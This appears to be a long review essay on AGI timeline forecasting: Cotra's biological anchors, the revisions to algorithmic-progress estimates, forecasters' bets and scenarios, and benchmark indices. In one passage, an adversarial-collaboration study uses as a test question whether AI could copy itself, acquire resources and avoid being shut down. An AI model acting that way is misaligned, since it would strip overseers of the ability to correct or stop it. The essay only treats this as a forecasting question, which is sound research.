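Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then, he wrote, most people in the debate expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. To find the mistake, he used John Crox's comparison of the report's forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

Alexander writes that Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year instead of rising by the forecast 30%. Physical compute also grew somewhat faster than expected, partly because companies ran training for longer.

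Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed to cover it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

- At 3.6-fold a year, it takes 21.6 years, which leads from 2020 to about 2042.
- At 10.7-fold a year, it takes 11.7 years, which leads to about 2032.

If we correct only the figure for algorithms, growth is about 8.3-fold and reaching the target takes 13 years. So this one parameter accounts for most of the change, as Alexander says.

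But Alexander's first calculation gives 2042, ten years earlier than Cotra's median of 2052, which he is trying to explain. The growth rate attributed to the forecasters, 3.6-fold a year, is probably too high. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give about 2.5-fold, and Crox's own write-up gives the same number for Davidson's model. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which leads to 2050. The forecasters therefore seem to have underestimated growth by even more than Alexander's comparison suggests.

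Cotra had relied mainly on one study of algorithms, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a task that no AI had yet done. On a logarithmic scale, her reduction accounts for about a third of the shortfall, and the study's estimate accounts for the rest. Alexander says later research found that progress is much slower on easy tasks such as AlexNet's than on hard ones, because people have already found most of the easy improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

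### How secure the new figure for algorithms is

Forecasters now use a figure of about three and could be making a similar mistake, though different methods support it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay for a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the relation between training compute and the length of the tasks that models can complete.

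However, these methods measure slightly different things. Prices reflect the cost of running a model. A developer can lower that cost by training a smaller model for longer, but this may use more training compute.

The source of the gains is also unclear. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI researchers implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to account for this by testing individual innovations in small models. Those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the published literature added less than another tenfold, which leaves a gain of more than 200-fold unexplained by either group.

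*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes much of the missing gain to improvements that help more as training runs get larger. It estimates that two changes account for 88% of the total. One was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3. The other was the rebalancing of model size and data that produced Chinchilla.

Estimates in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imply that, with the actual growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Forecasters usually multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency as if the two were independent. If they aren't, slower growth in compute would also slow growth in efficiency.

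*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more sceptical still. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have produced the Transformer itself and perhaps another tenfold gain. Spread over seven or eight years, the tenfold gain is about 35% a year, close to what Cotra assumed. But the paper counts some other kinds of improvement separately, so the 35% figure doesn't cover all algorithmic progress.

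Selection bias can also distort estimates of algorithmic progress, because researchers usually base them on models that companies chose to build, and those companies differ in both compute and skill. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, some of the gains from algorithms will look like gains from compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. The estimate will be too high if the best algorithms come from developers with little compute. In simulations, this bias changed the result by up to a factor of four. A speculative calculation from experimental results suggests that Epoch AI's estimate could be nine times too high, though the evidence for that is weak.

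Moderate errors in the growth rate of efficiency would matter less now than they did in 2020. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency only doubles, their combined growth takes 14 years to reach twelve orders of magnitude. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, it takes 11. The difference is only three years because physical compute is growing so fast, and it would be larger if that growth slowed.

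### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that he kept her way of estimating the compute required but added the effect of AI on AI research. He divided research on software and chips into many tasks, and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow to get from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which improves the next generation of AI. According to Alexander, this moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

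Alexander then says that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but he leaves out an important step. In the online version of the model, AI originally automated the whole economy in 2040, and Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved that date only to late 2034.

Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model relates the share of tasks AI can do to its effective compute, so a higher starting share brings full automation closer. This change cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox admitted that it was the more debatable of his two changes and that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with evidence. His scenarios ran from 2026, which was clearly too early, to 2035, with an average of 2030.

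The measured growth rates therefore account for only about half of the move to 2030. The rest depends on a guess about how useful AI already was, and on the assumption that its usefulness shows how far it still has to go.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the report's whole approach in a long imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use calculation so differently that the total for one is almost no guide to the total for the other. He also expected AGI to come from methods that nobody could yet describe, for which Cotra's parameters might be meaningless. He pointed out that her date fitted "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away.

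Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that Cotra had not assumed AGI would come from deep learning. He argued that if developers can afford to build AGI by brute force in a certain year, they will probably have built it by then, by that method or a cheaper one. He made the same point in another essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He also denied that past forecasts follow Platt's law closely, and noted that people who used Cotra's report reached very different dates. His own median was about 40 years away, while some people he knew expected transformative AI within 15.

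Karnofsky's argument is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to refute. If 2050 is only a loose upper bound, AGI in 2030 is consistent with it. Cotra recommended treating her dates as a rough central estimate, which we can score. Epoch AI gives her probability of transformative AI before 2030 as about 8%. If it arrives by then, a forecaster who gave it 50% will have beaten her by a Bayes factor of about 6.

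Yudkowsky replied to the idea of an upper bound by arguing that brute force might not work at all. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore couldn't prove him wrong. Later models are much better than GPT-4, but they also relied on new kinds of training, so they don't cleanly test a claim about the GPT design alone. He also offered few dates for AGI, so we can't score him against Cotra. The closest he came was an even bet on 2030, which he didn't make entirely seriously.

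They also disagreed about whether AI would need a new paradigm. Alexander argues that it hasn't so far. He describes the reasoning models of 2024 as a bend in the curve, too small to count as the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. Critics of his article replied that these models were exactly that kind of breakthrough. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. The critics therefore think the new methods must explain much of the improvement.

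Others answered that letting a model work for longer gives a large gain only once, because running the model soon costs more than hiring a person. Reasoning models still depend on large pretrained models, so compute remains relevant. But they changed what developers get for their compute, and Cotra's model could not represent that.

### A successful method or a fit after the fact

Nostalgebraist had also criticised the report, arguing that it mostly restated an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, so that developers would eventually have enough compute for almost any method. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single study of image classifiers. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about the price of computers but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI for dangerous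 behaviour, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities. A range of values for algorithmic progress would have given more probability to early dates.

Alexander defended the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the date. His critics replied that if a method gives serious weight to the computation done by ancient worms, we should also put less trust in its more sensible-looking results. They added that rough estimates work well only when each part is roughly right. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five, but Cotra's horizon alone covered nine orders of magnitude.

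Alexander also says the short horizon is already ruled out, because AI can do tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. This confuses the length of a task with the length of a training example. Cotra explicitly allowed that a model trained on short examples might learn to plan over long periods.

The larger problem is that people have reached similar dates by changing different parts of the model. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. None of her main changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, and she said she revised her forecast more because of thinking and conversation than because of events. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, recalls adjusting her spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. His main disagreement with her was that he thought AGI would need much less compute. Yudkowsky objected that if the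 same model can give 2030 or 2050, people are probably choosing numbers that suit their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

The corrected date was therefore mostly fitted after the fact. Cotra deserves credit for forecasting spending well and for building a model in which others could find the error. But when Alexander says that 2030 "matches the current vibes", he is comparing one forecast with others, many of which rely on the same trends. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the inference from the brain's computation to a model's abilities remains untested.

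Assuming effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3 and continues to do so, it passed the lifetime anchor in about 2024 and would reach the short-horizon anchor in late 2027, the medium-horizon anchor in 2031, the long-horizon anchor in 2034 and the evolution anchor in 2037. Passing the lifetime anchor without transformative AI was only weak evidence against the method, because Cotra had given that anchor a weight of 5%. Passing the short-horizon anchor without it would be stronger evidence, because that anchor has a weight of 20%. But each date is based on the middle of a range of compute estimates that covers several orders of magnitude.

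Cotra's model gives little guidance about what AI should be able to do between those dates. In 2020, she wrote that it implied the best models should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. That comparison is hard to test on a program that writes essays.

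## How forecasters who disagree choose a near-term test

In November 2023 Cotra spent three hours looking for better tests with two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. All three knew the same kind of model well but had reached very different dates. The online forum LessWrong published their conversation as *AI Timelines*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, asked them when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. They were forecasting when AI could do the jobs, which may be years before employers let it.

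### What the three disagreed about

Kokotajlo and Cotra expected the same route to transformative AI. Companies would keep improving language models until the models could do much of AI research, which would speed up progress. They disagreed about how soon this would happen. Kokotajlo thought developers could train a model mostly on short examples and add a small amount of practice on tasks lasting days. Cotra had come to find this plausible, but she thought language models were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples and unreliable on strange inputs. She expected that fixing each weakness would take larger models or more engineering. She also noted that the products of 2023 were about as good as she had expected those of 2021 to be.

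She gave the early scenario a 25% chance, while Kokotajlo gave it about 50%. She said such a gap is hard to argue about because either person could easily have picked up that much evidence somewhere. In odds, the gap is about a factor of three, and Jeffreys would have graded evidence of that strength as barely worth mentioning.

Erdil gave a 50% chance that he would eventually think Tom Davidson's compute-based model had captured most of what mattered. In that case he would roughly agree with Cotra, but otherwise he saw no clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. He put a one-in-three chance on AGI taking more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance on more than 175. He could name some possible obstacles, but he worried most that everyone had missed something, and it is hard to design a test for an obstacle nobody has thought of.

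### The observations that would change their minds

The best candidate for a near-term test was transfer, the use of skills learned in one setting in a very different one. Another forecaster asked Erdil to imagine an AI that had trained only on platform games, adventures and visual novels, and then became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. Erdil said seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards the shorter forecasts, and Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's view.

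But Kokotajlo didn't expect this kind of transfer soon either. He and Cotra both thought AI could speed up AI research without it, if developers trained the AI directly on that research. Cotra compared such an AI to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon but couldn't do office work. So failure on the game test wouldn't have counted against anyone's view, although success would have counted strongly against Erdil's.

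Other proposals failed because two of the three forecasters expected the same thing. Kokotajlo suggested discussing a published forecast of what language models would be like in 2030, but Cotra replied that it was tame compared with what both of them thought plausible. He also offered to describe how AGI might arrive by 2026. Cotra predicted that she would find the story believable but two to five times less likely than he did.

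He wrote the story anyway, in six stages, and asked each of them how likely AGI by 2027 would seem after each one.

| Stage of Kokotajlo's scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: a popular agent that works on tasks in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
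| 3. Early 2025: a larger model that plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and it roughly doubles the output of AI researchers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does almost all the research at the company that built it | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first stage would have moved neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil, since both already expected a better model than GPT-4. The first four stages together would have multiplied Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by 7. Because they roughly agreed on how strong the evidence would be, it would not have brought their forecasts closer. Kokotajlo and Erdil started 44 percentage points apart and would have been 60 points apart after stage 4.

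They would have agreed only at stage 5, and partly because of a misunderstanding. Erdil had read the stage as describing an AI that could do nearly all the work of running an AI company. When Cotra pointed out that the stage might cover only the research, he said his figure would then be well below 95% and might be almost the same as for stage 4.

None of the forecasters said how likely the stages themselves were, which we would need to know to score one forecaster against another. Their other answers do limit how likely they could have thought stage 4 was. If every path to AGI by 2027 goes through stage 4, the chance of AGI by then is the chance of reaching stage 4 multiplied by the chance of AGI after it. Kokotajlo gave 50% for AGI by 2027 and 90% for AGI by then if stage 4 is reached, which implies a 56% chance of reaching stage 4. The same calculation gives 27% for Cotra and 20% for Erdil.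 Reaching stage 4 on time would then favour Kokotajlo over Erdil by a Bayes factor of 2.8, which is less than one might expect given that their medians were 36 years apart.

Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a better test over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within four years AI would probably be able to do the engineering for them, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. If Erdil put the chance at just under 50%, spread evenly over the fifteen years, he gave about 13% to the first four, so success in that time would favour Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least three. By 2026, when programmers were leaving whole tasks to AI agents, Kokotajlo's forecast looked much better than Erdil's.

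### How the scenarios scored

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed the conversation in early 2025. He thought Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive, though he wasn't sure exactly what Kokotajlo had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario was a thought experiment and that his median forecast had been about a year later. Greenblatt also thought progress was clearly faster than in the world Erdil had described as his median. In that world, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after five years, and a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year after ten.

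The revenue milestone was reached about seven years early. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion. Its revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Erdil greatly underestimated the speed of commercial growth. This error is weaker evidence about AGI, because he offered the figure as part of a world in which AI companies resembled today's technology companies, "valuable but not economically transformative", and $33 billion is still a normal amount for a technology company to earn. Kokotajlo also didn't give a rival figure, so we can't calculate a Bayes factor.

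Erdil was impressed by the growth in revenue. In his reply to Greenblatt, he cut his median from 40 years to 30. He didn't cut it further because he thought progress on long, coherent work was only following its earlier trend.

Cotra shortened her forecast more, although her two main tests gave opposite results. She had funded new benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected models to need two or three years to reach top scores, but they seemed likely to need only a year to a year and a half. One reader objected that on one of these benchmarks, a set of security puzzles, most models still failed almost everything that had taken people more than 40 minutes. Another replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams. Cotra had also expected that before AI could do hour-long coding tasks, there would be an assistant that could book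 flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, but none had appeared. She wrote that if both the high scores and the assistant had come early, she would have agreed with Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo had always expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence, because a company with a good one would soon use it to speed up its own research. He therefore saw the lack of a useful assistant as hardly any evidence that superintelligence was far off. Cotra thought most people expect a technology to become gradually more useful long before it is powerful enough to be dangerous, so for them the lack of an assistant was evidence of a long wait. She considered it some evidence herself.

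In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months late, except that models still didn't learn continuously from their work. Others questioned whether parts of the description fit, especially for people who don't write code. One commenter thought you could argue for stage 3 but that the world was closer to stage 4. One reader suggested multiplying all the scenario's delays by 1.7, which would put stage 4 at the end of 2026. Erdil could no longer remember what he had understood by stage 4. Since he didn't believe there was a 30% chance of superintelligent AGI in the next few years, he concluded that he must have imagined something more impressive. He placed the world at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023. He had warned at the time that the stages were too vague to judge, and noted that this forecast had turned out better than many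 of his others.

### A wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had much less trouble with vagueness, but in a long public argument in late 2021 they struggled to find anything to bet on. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected AI to transform the economy gradually, with each advance visible beforehand. Yudkowsky expected slow and confusing progress followed by a sudden leap. Bets were hard to find because almost any trend is compatible with a sudden leap later.

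Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for the world's best school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They didn't bet money, but Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if it happened, or a Bayes factor of 2.

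In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems within the contest's time limits. Both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Yudkowsky had won, and Erdil's five-year milestone had been reached in less than two years.

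The Bayes factor is 16/8, or 2, and slightly more if the two men's actual probabilities were further apart than those limits. Someone who started at even odds between them would move to 67% for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the factor in Christiano's favour would have been only 92/84, or 1.1. So we could never have learned much from the bet, even though both men took it seriously and it had a clear result.

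Christiano had also written down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. These changes multiply the odds by about 2 and 2.3, close to the value of the bet itself. I trust the first update more than the second, because the medal looks more like the result of fast, visible progress than a sudden leap. DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold in 2024, although they took days over some problems, so the 2025 medal surprised people who had made their forecasts in 2022 much more than it surprised anyone watching a year before.

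Other forecasters did worse. In the 2022 tournament that also asked about the cost of training runs, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Yudkowsky gave that outcome about 7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

### A wager on ten tasks by 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a broader bet at the end of 2024. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a critic of the claim that larger models will lead to AGI, and Brundage had led policy research at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide the result.

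Some tasks test understanding, such as following the plot of a new film or novel, or learning almost any new video game within hours. Others require AI to reliably write biographies and legal briefs without inventing facts, produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. For the last three tasks, which are far harder, AI would have to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

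The other seven tasks aren't enough for Brundage to win, so the bet depends on the last three, which are the hardest to judge. If AI does only one of those three, he needs all seven of the others. AI's recent proofs of long-open theorems make discovery the most likely of the three, but the judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if he lost the bet, and Brundage would give $20,000 if he lost. Brundage should accept those terms only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%, and Marcus should accept if he thinks Brundage's chance is anything below that. Brundage must therefore have been very confident, but Marcus could have taken the bet even if he thought Brundage would probably win. The Bayes factor favoring Brundage's view over Marcus's after a Brundage win might be barely above 1, unless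 we use what Marcus has said elsewhere to estimate how likely he thought that was. The bet has a year left, and only Brundage can win it before then.

### Looking for better questions systematically

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, has tried a more formal way to find good tests. Its researchers score a question by its "value of information", meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind about a larger question.

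Suppose, to simplify, that a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 5% chance of appearing. If it appeared, she would raise her estimate to 48%, and if it didn't, she would lower it to 8%. Her expected change is 5% of 38 points plus 95% of 2 points, or 3.8 points. Another sign has a 50% chance of appearing. She would move to 12% if it appeared and 8% if it didn't, an expected change of only 2 points. An unlikely event can therefore make a better question than a more likely one if it would change her forecast enough.

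The institute used this idea to build conditional trees. An interviewer asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change her forecast, then asks her to assume it has happened and name the next one. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Only eight people judged the questions, but the result suggests that people usually choose questions because they are interesting, without checking whether the answers would matter.

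An informative question may still fail to settle a disagreement, since both sides might change their minds in the same direction. In 2023 the institute studied this through an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. It recruited 22 people in two groups. One group, all AI experts, gave a median probability of 20% to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the other, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

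The two groups of forecasters spent weeks looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and could narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. By the end, neither group had moved much towards the other.

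This result is discouraging because the participants had time and help and were trying to find a test. It concerns the danger of AI more than its arrival date. But the groups were closer when they considered the next thousand years, giving 30% and 40% to a wider class of very bad outcomes from AI, so much of their disagreement was probably about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such outcomes.

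In 2025 the institute started a panel of more than 300 experts, whom it surveys every month for three years, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. In an early round, the experts gave on average a 23% chance to a rapid scenario, in which by 2030 AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks, and a 28% chance to a slow one. The panel's main advantage is that the same people answer repeatedly. By 2026 some of their short-term forecasts had come due, so researchers could start checking whether the more accurate forecasters also had different expectations for 2030 than the rest.

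### Newman's indicators

Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the company behind what became Google Docs, took a less formal approach in early 2025. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* he described the slowest and fastest scenarios for AI progress that he found plausible, then looked for where they differed. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people, at a reasonable cost, in more than 95% of economic activity.

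In the slow story, AI keeps getting better at neat problems with clear answers but disappoints at everything else, and by 2035 it has changed the economy about as much as the smartphone changed daily life. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why such uneven progress would limit AI's effect. If AI does a share p of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. If AI does half the job, the work goes only twice as fast, and a tenfold gain requires AI to do 90%.

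In the fast scenario, AI produces its own training data and speeds up AI research, and several breakthroughs let it learn from experience and handle messy work. Even then, Newman struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a lot of luck.

He thought the best indicator would be how much AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders might not be able to see it. He therefore listed signs that the public could observe:

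- Reasoning models improve at tasks without clear right answers.
- AI does work that requires searching through a company's own files, such as planning a marketing campaign.
- Models make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick.
- People use agents widely, for tasks that last hours and then longer.
- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts.
- Companies release a larger model that is better at many things at once, and keep spending more on data centres.
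- At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models.

On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

The list is useful because Newman wrote down the slow story first. That story already includes excellent scores in mathematics and on tests of AI research, so such scores can't count as evidence for the fast one. The signs that best separate the two stories are success at messy work and new methods of learning, and the record on these was mixed by 2026. Coding agents had spread well beyond enthusiasts, contrary to the slow story. Continuous learning, the breakthrough Newman most wanted to see, had not clearly arrived in the first part of the year.

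Newman gave no probabilities, so a mixed record can't be scored. He also acknowledged that regulation or inertia could delay adoption even if AGI were near. That is true, but it lets someone who believes in the fast path explain away some of the missing signs.

### What makes a good test

A good test is one to which the two sides assign different probabilities, so both should write theirs down first. Seven independent results as strong as the Olympiad medal would count as decisive evidence on Jeffreys's scale, but fewer would not. Forecasters have rarely agreed on even one such test.

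The test should also resolve early enough to be useful, which usually makes it less informative, because forecasters who disagree about the next decade tend to expect similar things next year. Kokotajlo and Erdil would have agreed completely at stage 5, with almost no time left to act on the answer. A test at stage 2 would have left years to act but at most doubled their odds. It therefore makes sense to look for early events that one side thinks very unlikely, as Kokotajlo and Erdil did over dinner, and to look across several kinds of ability.

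An AI system should be able to pass the test only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. The Olympiad is a good test in this respect because its problems are new each year and people mark the proofs. Many benchmarks are less reliable because their questions leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that are run by organisations outside the AI companies and that either stay secret under strict access controls or change their questions every month. Even if a test is secret, a company can still spend heavily on one famous goal. A gold medal in mathematics is good publicity, and Christiano said in advance that an early win would partly show how much engineering effort companies were willing to make.

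Finally, the test should still measure something after models improve. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years, so a benchmark chosen today may be useless well before 2030. A medal is also limited, because a model that has won gold can't win anything better. Revenue has no maximum, and publicly traded companies must publish it, although it depends on prices and customers as well as on what models can do. If Erdil and Kokotajlo had each forecast a range for AI companies' revenue for every year up to 2033, that would have tested their views better than the Olympiad, and they could have started scoring their forecasts after a year.

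## The slowdown reported in 2024 and 2025 and what followed

From late 2024 to the end of 2025, people who disagreed about AGI mostly argued about new models. Sceptics took several releases as proof that progress from scaling had stalled, while optimists thought the same releases showed progress continuing on trend. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had already raised the central question in his 2023 essay *Will scaling work?*, written as a debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic.

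### Patel's question about data

The Skeptic starts from a rough estimate that training a language model that could write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP. Under the 2022 recipe of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, that training run would need about 6 × 10^17 tokens. The Skeptic thinks developers have about 100,000 times less text than that, and complains that people hear "five orders of magnitude" and imagine that a few twofold improvements could close the gap. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on how OpenAI trained that model, quotes a prediction that researchers would accumulate gains in data efficiency, "10% here, 20% there". Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 63 separate gains of 20%.

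So the argument depended on whether models could produce good training data themselves. The Believer expects reinforcement learning to become practical once a model occasionally gets the right answer. If one attempt in 100 at a long proof succeeds, a developer can reward that attempt, and soon ten in 100 succeed. The Skeptic replies that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning adds new abilities rather than bringing out ones the model already has.

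Patel thought language models would never get near AGI if this failed. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and chips, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right.

### Bad news and a new method

The worst news about pretraining came in three press reports, in quick succession, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, *Is AI progress slowing down?*). Many people in the industry then changed their minds about scaling, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who was probably the best-known advocate of scaling.

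But OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, the reinforcement learning used to train such models hadn't seemed to work before 2023 because models made so many mistakes at each step that they almost never reached a correct answer that could be rewarded. Once they were good enough to succeed sometimes, progress was fast, as the Believer had predicted. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing, while the finished o1 scored 70%, about as well as people with PhDs in the relevant field.

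The method also eased the data shortage. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that a program has confirmed are correct, and train the next model on them. Those solutions contain every step of the reasoning, which most internet text leaves out. Inference scaling helped too, because a model that reasons reliably can use more time. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it thought for up to 100 times longer.

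This solved Patel's problem only for subjects with checkable answers, and it didn't fully persuade him. The question he had treated as decisive in 2023 got a fairly clear answer, but by December 2025 his main doubt had changed. He was now arguing that AI couldn't learn most jobs without a way to keep learning from its work.

### One scale for about 40 benchmarks

No single benchmark can show whether progress slowed over these years, because the early ones soon became too easy and the later ones were too hard for older models. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as a combination of nearly 40 benchmarks. The method, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In simplified form:

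expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2, a model whose ability is ten points higher should score 88%, and one whose ability is ten points lower should score 12%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because models with scores on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale.

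Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points on the scale and GPT-5 scores 150. As with IQ, the size of a point depends on the statistical model, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which isn't necessarily twice as much useful ability.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as tests

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the nearest thing to a test of pretraining alone. OpenAI used roughly ten times GPT-4's compute and didn't train the model to reason at length. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the errors, so a model that got one question in ten wrong would get one in 14 wrong, a change many users would hardly notice.

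The table compares four models with the trend that Epoch AI fitted to the record-setting models of each kind, using data from September 2026.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend on that date | Common reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 (without reasoning) | Disappointment |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 (reasoning) | A flop |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 (reasoning) | Coding agents finally work |
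| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 (reasoning) | A leap |

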